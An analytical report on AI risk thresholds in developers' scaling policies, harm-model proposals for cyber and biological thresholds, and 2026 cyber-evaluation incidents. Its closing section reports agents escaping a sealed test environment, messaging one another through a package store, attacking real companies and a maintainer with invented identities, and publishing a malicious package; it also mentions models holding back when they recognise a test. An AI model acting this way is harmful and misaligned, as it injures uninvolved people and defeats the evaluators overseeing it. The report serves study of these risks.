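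The trial is still the kind of evidence calibration requires. It links models' known scores on biology tests to what people did with those models in the lab, and suggests that high scores in mid-2025 did not mean a large benefit to novices. If so, the May 2025 trigger may have been a false alarm, though by Anthropic's account a tolerable one. Researchers cannot use the trial to set a threshold for trained scientists, who have different gaps in their knowledge. It also provides little evidence about the models on sale when it appeared, which were more capable than the ones the novices used. In principle, researchers could extend the result to newer models by giving old and new models the same written tests and comparing scores. But if both pass nearly everything, the scores cannot distinguish a model that helped novices slightly from one that might help them a great deal.

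### What version 3.0 put in place of the levels

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It kept capability thresholds but attached two sets of measures to each. Anthropic plans to take the first set regardless of what its competitors do, and thinks the whole industry should take the second to keep catastrophic risk low. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Under most of these recommendations, a developer would make a strong argument that its systems are safe, but the policy does not specify which tests the argument must rest on.

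The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic set a target of January 2027 and declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This kind of promise is much easier to check than "ASL-4, to follow", although Anthropic may also change the goals.

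Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, who might misuse them, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Outside reviewers may see a nearly complete version and publish their criticisms. The policy requires such a review if a report's redactions stop an outsider from judging its conclusions and the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review of all or part of a report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

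An appendix retains a commitment to delay, with a threshold that depends on competitors' progress as well as on Anthropic's own model. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

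### CB-1 and CB-2 in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic applies two of the thresholds in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so improvements in everyone's tools don't make it easier for a model to stay below the threshold.

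According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the thresholds, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 because it could save even experts substantial time. It still rated the catastrophic risk as very low but not negligible, because classifiers and access controls limited users' access to the capability. In June 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and gentic.news reports that it introduced protective measures for both thresholds.

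The CB-2 decision rested on new wording. The threshold Anthropic added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes, so a large amount of help could be enough to cross it. Since version 3.3, which took effect two weeks before the card, the model must be able to substitute for the scarce expert. Anthropic made the change to track the threat more closely, and there is a case for it, because a tool can save a team of virologists some time without removing what has kept such weapons rare. Substitution is also harder to demonstrate, so the new wording will produce fewer findings that a model has crossed the threshold.

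Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, in an independent assessment of the public evidence, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run. The newest automated CB-2 test it could identify, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026. Evaluations with human experts are closer to the real question, but they are slow, which leaves CB-2 testing vulnerable to the delay that weakened the wet-lab trial.

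If Anthropic applies the CB-2 protections whether or not it finds the threshold crossed, the finding affects what the company has to report more than what it has to do. It makes little difference to Anthropic's own plan, which only extends ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and adds some policy work. The industry recommendation is far more demanding. It calls for security that would probably have to match RAND's level SL4, one below the level RAND considers unattainable, and for safeguards that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably defeat. Once Anthropic declares CB-2 crossed, it has to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets that recommendation.

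### A threshold crossed by expectation

The threshold for automated AI research is meant to identify when AI speeds up its own development. In version 2.1, Anthropic set one threshold at fully automating entry-level research and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of progress. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. As a precaution, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced the policy. The nearest equivalent threshold in version 3.4 applies to a model that could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The older threshold was also meant to make Anthropic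 argue that its models would not sabotage its work, and that purpose moved to the separate threshold for misaligned AI.

The other way to cross the current threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automated research plausibly among the causes. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If training normally gains threefold from more computation and threefold from better methods each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and at double speed it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic has had to clarify this definition twice. In July 2026 it added that a steady or slowing overall pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing acceleration.

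An external review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 gives 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

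On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had described that model as below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about a trend and the card is about one model.

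The policy permits this, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Allowing expectations makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced the models, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it noticed a significant acceleration in the past only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast against data as they can an observed trend, so they need to see what went into it. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing the forecasts for future models, and the filing does not identify the models or the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

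The consequences of the determination are also unclear. The rules on automatic outside review and on delay apply to highly capable models, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model qualifies. It is still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering another revision of the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

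### Did the commitment weaken when it began to bind?

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi argues that the company broke promises others had relied on. He credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but thinks the change has made future trust harder, both between developers and between developers and governments. In a follow-up post, he describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

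In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, Zvi expects more generally that a developer whose model technically crosses a line but seems harmless will move the line or find another way round it. He also expects the same developer to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. If he is right, the decision in both cases depends on the developer's judgement and very little on the threshold. He would rather see developers honour a threshold even when they think the crossing should not count.

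Anthropic replies that the risk to the public depends on every developer. If the careful ones stop and the others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, argued for the rewrite because he thought specific commitments had been the wrong strategy from the start and ambitious public goals work better. Unlike Kaplan's argument, his would still hold if competitors agreed to the same limits.

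Neither reply removes the harm that Zvi describes. A promise to stop is most valuable to outsiders when the company has a lot to lose by stopping, and competition was foreseeable in 2023. But a company that keeps a badly drawn threshold for the sake of consistency may also do harm, by spending its effort on the wrong danger or by pretending that an ambiguous result is clear.

The timing of the changes looks bad for Anthropic. It narrowed the security standard in the month the standard took effect, replaced the entry-level research threshold two weeks after struggling to rule it out, and redefined CB-2 two weeks before a card that applied the new definition. But people usually discover that a threshold is badly worded when a model gets close to it, so honest recalibration would produce much the same pattern. The November filing is some evidence in Anthropic's favor, because the company declared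 the threshold met when it could have kept waiting for observed data. Outsiders could more easily tell honest recalibration from self-serving changes if Anthropic fixed in advance what evidence would justify a revision and let someone else approve it. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

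Anthropic also points to restraint that no rule required. Since version 3.1, its policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that in November 2026 the company delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a general halt to AI development but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The delay shows that the company will accept some disadvantage for safety, but competitors and governments cannot predict when it will do so again, which an if-then commitment was supposed to make possible.

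### Intermediate warning levels

One proposal would keep thresholds but change what happens when it is unclear whether a model has crossed one. gentic.news summarises the argument that the present arrangement is biased towards finding that a model has not crossed. Evidence of a crossing is slow and expensive to gather, so a developer is likely to have too little of it, and the default finding is "not crossed". Adding a warning level below the threshold, at a point that is easier to measure, would reverse the default. Once a model passed that level, the developer would have to treat it as dangerous until it had good evidence to the contrary.

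Suppose a decisive laboratory trial takes six months and a developer releases a new model every two. The trial's results will describe a model three releases old. Under a plain threshold, the developer would release each new model as "not crossed" while the trial runs. With a warning level at, say, 60% on a written test that takes a day, the developer would apply the stronger safeguards at once to every model scoring above that, and could remove them later if the trial's results were reassuring.

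This is what Anthropic did for Opus 4 in 2025 and Mythos 5 in 2026, but it decided case by case. A warning level would make the precaution a rule. Anthropic has come close to adopting one before. In version 2.0 of its scaling policy, it turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided into a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. In version 3.4, it notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated research.

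A warning level needs calibrating too. If developers set it on tests that nearly every new model passes, it will always be on, and the trials meant to switch it off will keep finishing too late to apply to current models. That may be tolerable if the warning only requires classifiers, which cost a company relatively little. It would be much harder to sustain if the warning required SL4 security or a halt in training. A developer under commercial pressure would then have the same reasons to redefine the warning level as to redefine the threshold above it.

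## Deriving a threshold from estimated harm

Anthropic postponed its cyber threshold until it knew more about the risk, then dropped it. Another approach is to estimate the harm in advance and work backwards to a test result. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball, Lafuerza and Grey try this for cyber attacks and biological weapons, and use a different method for automated AI research. They want minimum thresholds that every developer could share and an outside auditor could check, though any developer could set stricter ones.

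### Harm with and without the AI

For each type of attack, they calculate the expected harm per year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The AI's contribution is the expected harm with the AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose that without the AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 0.5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That is 50 successes and $100 million of harm. Suppose that with the AI, they make 12,000 attempts and 0.7% succeed, for 84 successes and $168 million of harm. The AI then adds $68 million of expected harm a year.

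Of that, $28 million comes from the 2,000 extra attempts, 14 of which succeed. The other $40 million comes from the original 10,000 attempts, of which 70 now succeed instead of 50. The general formula includes both amounts, but the paper's cyber calculation includes only the extra attempts.

Harm also depends on who can use the model, so the total must be multiplied by a factor for how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through an API (an interface for sending requests to the model) and 2 for open weights, which anyone can copy and strip of safeguards. For a trusted-access programme that checks customers' identities, it ranges from 0.001 for petty criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

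### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording

OpenAI's April 2025 policy defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

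Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 has one level, for a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because this threshold depends on expected harm, while OpenAI's levels depend on what the model can do, a model that only a few vetted security teams could use might be High under OpenAI's policy and still fall below DeepMind's threshold.

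Neither company gives a number. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, warn that qualifiers such as "reasonably" and "meaningful" let the boundary shift as models improve. OpenAI's 2023 draft did include a number, suggesting that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that test, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

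Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so one minimum could cover both. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies.

### The cyber calculation

The calculation starts from the cost of cybercrime without AI. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 published estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. They then made their own by scaling up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world and adding figures for security spending. By their estimate, individuals lose about $200 billion a year, businesses lose about $200 billion, and defence costs another $100 billion, for a total of $500 billion (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). The study has not had formal peer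 review.

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. They attribute $80 billion to phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), based on 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and a cost of $10,000 per successful attack. They attribute $100 billion to ransomware attacks on large companies (locking files until the victim pays), based on 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and a cost of $4 million per successful attack. They acknowledge choosing these inputs so that the ten totals would add up to $500 billion. They also attribute the whole sum to successful attacks, although about a fifth of it is spending on prevention.

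They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They assume 20% more phishing attempts, of which 12% succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. They also assume 10% more ransomware attempts on large companies, with a 60% success rate, which adds $12 billion. The ten rows add a total of $67.9 billion a year.

The 60% comes from a proxy test in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network called TLO. Each model in the table could use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per run.

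| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues use Mythos Preview's range result, 6 out of 10, as the success rate for extra attacks on real companies. They also estimate this rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, using figures from a ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The second estimate is 8.4%, about a seventh of the first, and Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the difference. With 8.4%, the two rows that depend on the range result would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

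### What happens when one input changes

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a rough limit on acceptable added harm. They take the figure from California's SB 53, which counts damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. If public access to the model adds $67.9 billion in harm a year, safeguards must cut exposure to 1/67.9 of the public level, or about 1.5%, to stay within the limit.

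That percentage moves a long way within the interval for the cost of cybercrime:

| Cost of cybercrime per year | Harm added by public access | Exposure that keeps added harm to $1 billion | Rise in cybercrime that adds $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% | 1% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Other inputs matter about as much. The calculation leaves out any rise in the success rate of attacks that criminals would have attempted anyway. If established criminals in the three less sophisticated attacker tiers became as successful as the newcomers, the added harm would be about $164 billion, and the permitted exposure would fall to 0.6%. The main estimate also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If better defences removed three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, common malware and similar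 high-volume crime, the total would drop to $30.7 billion.

Estimated harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion limit in all these cases. Anterola and colleagues make a firm claim only about public access, and they are right to be cautious about the rest. They estimate that trusted access would add $0.32 billion in harm, but nobody has measured the multipliers behind that figure. If the multipliers were all a little more than three times as high, trusted access would exceed the limit too.

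The result for public access is firm partly because the limit, one billion dollars, is only 0.2% of the current harm from cybercrime. Any widely available tool that makes scam emails noticeably more convincing could plausibly add that much, even if it is not a frontier model. A limit that nearly every useful model exceeds misses few dangerous models, but it cannot help a developer decide which models need stronger safeguards.

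No result on the cyber range would bring the harm estimate anywhere near the $1 billion limit. A model that never completes the range still adds $49.9 billion, because the calculation assumes the same increases in phishing and other high-volume crime whatever the range result. GPT-5.5's two complete attacks bring the total to $55.9 billion, and Mythos Preview's six bring it to $67.9 billion.

### The proposed minimum

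Anterola and colleagues therefore don't derive their cyber threshold from the dollar figures, and they say the threshold would stand even if those figures changed. They propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole range attack at all, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a preset number of trials. No model had done so before 2026, and they consider a change from no successes to some easier to defend than a cut-off at, say, 5%. Higher levels would cover finding real vulnerabilities and breaking into hardened targets.

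The rule is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold. It applies when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of true completion rates consistent with the observed result, is above zero. But the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten, it is about 0.25%. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one complete attack, so a single lucky run can still trigger the threshold. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would mean at least two successes in ten, but the choice of 1% would then need to be justified.

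The number of trials also matters. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues report a success rate below 5% for models with no successes, but ten failures in a row are consistent with a true rate as high as about 26%. A model that fails with 100 million tokens may also succeed with more, since going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

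### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

As a precaution, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) treated that model as High in cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had treated any model as High in that category at launch. The model completed none of its ten attacks on the range, so the proposed minimum would not have applied to it. Among OpenAI's models in the table, GPT-5.5 would have been the first to trigger the minimum, eleven weeks later.

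Anterola and colleagues support their threshold by noting that the first models to complete attacks were those in which OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute recognised a meaningful change. The February decision weakens that argument, because OpenAI had already acted on a model that had completed no attacks. A shared minimum may reasonably be looser than one company's practice, but the proposed threshold would have applied later than the wording it is meant to harmonise. It would have made more difference at Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold when it announced Mythos Preview.

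In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High based on its test results. Anterola and colleagues report that the company added safeguards, launched a trusted-access programme and presented its cyber tests as ruling out Critical. The programme may lower the expected harm, but it could not change the classification, because OpenAI defines its classifications without regard to who has access.

### Why the method gives no number for biological weapons

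Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but measure harm in casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Some stages, such as acquiring a pathogen, have alternative routes, and the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single route. For example, two independent routes with chances of 10% and 20% give a combined chance of 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%.

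Biosecurity researchers have no useful record of attempts or successes to put into the formula, because sophisticated biological attacks have been almost unknown in modern times. The number of casualties is also hypothetical. Specialists can estimate the chance that a novice would complete a given stage of an attack, but there are too few real attacks to check those estimates against. Cybersecurity researchers have breach reports and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks.

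The available tests also cover the wrong stages. Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning an attack, but no agreed test covers turning a pathogen into a weapon or delivering it. Trials that give people real or simulated tasks come closer. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. A model that recognised the trial might also have held back. The wet-lab trial with novices was just as hard to interpret.

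Anterola and colleagues argue that better information does little to raise the overall risk while the physical stages remain difficult. With invented chances of 30% for planning, 2% for acquisition and 10% for delivery, an attempt succeeds 0.06% of the time. If AI raises the planning chance to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.18%, which is still small but triples the expected number of casualties. Tripling the acquisition chance instead would have the same effect.

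Anterola and colleagues would like to set a threshold that applies when AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by some fixed factor, such as 2, but only if the gains come mainly from acquisition, weaponisation and delivery. The formula doesn't justify that restriction, since it treats a threefold gain the same at every stage. A better reason to watch the physical stages is that models have little room left to improve on planning, so any further increase must come from other stages. Nobody has yet produced the estimates for each stage that such a threshold needs, and Anterola and colleagues present their threshold as a specification for future work.

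### A break in the trend of AI progress

Thresholds for automated AI research are based on a sudden acceleration in AI progress rather than on estimated harm, because faster research could make many different harms more likely. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. The proposed common threshold is progress at five times the trend for at least three months.

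Progress is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into one score. The rate of progress is the gain in score between two of a company's leading models, divided by the time between their releases. A company crosses the threshold when that rate is at least five times its earlier trend, over a gap of at least three months.

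They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a chart in Anthropic's system card. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's scores rose by 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, they rose by 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The later rate is 2.7 times the earlier one, well below the threshold of five times. Crossing that threshold in three months would take a gain of about 20 points.

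Anterola and colleagues justify a threshold of five times the trend by showing that it can produce the same gain as Anthropic's doubling. Three months at five times the normal pace produce fifteen months' worth of progress, a gain of twelve months. A year at double the normal pace produces twenty-four months' worth, which is also a gain of twelve months.

The match holds only for those durations. If Anthropic kept up 2.7 times the trend for a full year, it would gain about twenty months, far more than it would gain from a year at double the trend, without crossing the proposed threshold. The choice is deliberate, since the threshold is meant to be a minimum that all three companies have already implicitly accepted. But the shared threshold would therefore miss a sustained acceleration that Anthropic's own wording is supposed to catch.

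Outsiders can at least check this measure easily, unlike Anthropic's unpublished forecasts. It can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, because more computation would have the same effect. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress might justify stronger safeguards whatever the cause, because other risks from AI, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and job losses, would increase with it. A company could also hide an acceleration by delaying a release, so auditors would sometimes need to know when a model became available internally.

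### Precise figures from uncertain inputs

The obvious objection to the cyber model is that its $67.9 billion total looks like a measurement. The success rate for two of the ten rows comes from a test, the overall scale comes from surveys, and Anterola and colleagues chose nearly everything else. They did not carry the uncertainty through the calculation, so the total has no interval. Ziosi and colleagues warn against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and a regulator who saw only the total might well make that mistake.

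They defend the method by arguing that it opens every assumption to challenge. Someone with better data on ransomware can replace that row and recalculate, which nobody can do with a phrase like "sufficient uplift". This is a good reason to publish the model, and the checks above were possible only because the inputs are public. But it is a much weaker reason for setting a threshold from the result before anyone has replaced the guesses.

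A harm model can also leave out a type of harm. Anterola and colleagues attribute only about $0.25 billion of the added harm to the most sophisticated attackers, and none of their ten rows covers computer worms, which are programs that spread between machines by themselves. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines historical cases, a harm model and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. It estimates that worms would plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful exploits. That may never happen, but if it did, worms alone would exceed the $1 billion limit.

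Asking more estimators does not necessarily settle how much harm to expect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, had human experts and a language model estimate the harm in the same risk model. The language model's estimates were substantially more pessimistic about how useful an AI that had mastered Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would be to attackers. Murray and colleagues found the language model's estimates internally consistent, but this does not show that they are accurate.

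### Updating an input with new evidence

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using Bayesian methods to replace such guesses gradually. An expert's estimate serves as the prior, or starting belief, and new data revise it into a posterior. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting the expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases.

Suppose an expert estimates that 20% of the extra attacks on large companies would succeed, and is as confident as if they had observed 4 successes in 20 attempts. Investigators then find 12 successes in 30 real attempts. The combined record is 16 in 50, so the estimate rises to 32%, and the added harm from those attacks rises from $6 billion to $9.6 billion. If the expert had been as confident as 200 observed attempts would justify, the same evidence would have raised the estimate only to about 23%.

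A Bayesian network links many such estimates, so that evidence about one changes the others. Jackson and colleagues sketch one for phishing, in which the AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. They leave the probabilities blank but cite a study in which 54% of people clicked links in messages from a fully automated AI system. The rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12% for traditional phishing.

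Suppose a small network uses those figures, and before any test, evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a new model writes at expert level. The expected click rate is then halfway between 12% and 54%, or 33%. They give the model a writing test that an expert-level model passes 80% of the time and a weaker model passes 20% of the time. A pass is four times as likely from an expert-level model, so it raises the chance that the model is expert-level to 80% and the expected click rate to about 46%. A fail would lower the chance to 20% and the expected click rate to about 20%.

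Adaptation changes how much evidence a test result provides. If an expert-level model sometimes recognises the test and underperforms, it might pass only half the time. A fail would then leave a 38% chance that the model is expert-level, instead of 20%. To correct for this, evaluators would need to know how often models behave this way.

Evaluators rarely know any of these pass rates. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, and note that nobody has the outcome data to validate a network for intolerable risks. Those data will be hard to get for cybercrime, because Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that damage figures are too incomplete to reveal a gradual rise caused by AI, even after it has happened. They suggest watching narrower signs, such as AI-generated code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes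 in the labour market for fraud. Evaluators could use each of these to update one input long before anyone could measure a change in the $500 billion.

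## Cyber evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

Crime statistics are of little use for measuring what AI adds to cyber attacks, so cyber thresholds depend heavily on evaluations in which a model attacks mock targets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that models under evaluation had gone beyond their mock targets and acted against real people or organisations. This turned the evaluations into field tests whose targets did not know they were taking part.

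### Why evaluators switch off safeguards

Developers release their models with classifiers that block most requests for help with cyber attacks. If evaluators left the classifiers on, a low score might only show that the classifiers worked. A capability threshold is supposed to determine which safeguards a model needs, so evaluators have to find out what the model can do without them. One assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list is that evaluators draw out a system's full ability.

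Internet access is more contentious. Human attackers download tools and look things up, and a model that cannot do so may score below its real ability, so AISI allowed access. Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for several developers, argues that without controlled access "threat scenarios lose fidelity", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

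Isolation can also distort a test. If a task depends on a file that exists only online, cutting the internet connection makes the task impossible, so failing it doesn't measure the model's skill. A persistent model may then look for another way to get a passing score. Impossible or broken tasks contributed to several of the 2026 incidents.

### Deliberate internet access

To compare two cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

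In the most serious case, an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

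The instructions were part of the cause. According to OpenAI (2026), they listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the internet connection was for. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, which led the agent to wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Misconfiguration cannot be the whole explanation, because in other runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

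AISI had accepted the risk of live access for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Any evaluator could make the same mistake, because the containment a test needs depends on the model's capability, which the test is meant to measure.

### A connection left open by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 past evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, which made up three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All six runs took place in or around test environments built by Irregular. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular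 had left the connection open.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

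The search had missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It had found the incident while gathering material for an outside review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept calling the real internet a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript, with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked, and stopped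 only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the connection would have prevented the incident without making the model less prone to attack.

In a similar case, an OpenAI model exploited a real website whose address matched a fictional target's. Irregular also ran this test, and the model had also been told that it had no internet access. Developers who share a contractor can share its errors, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than it looks.

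### Agents that broke out of isolation

OpenAI's incident began during a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. They could install software from an internal package store but could not contact the internet directly. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used the store to leave one another messages, then escaped the environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the store. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. They obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

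OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands launched, joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

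Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They soon worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as correct answers, but they expected the automated scorer to reject strings obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had not built such a check. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers.

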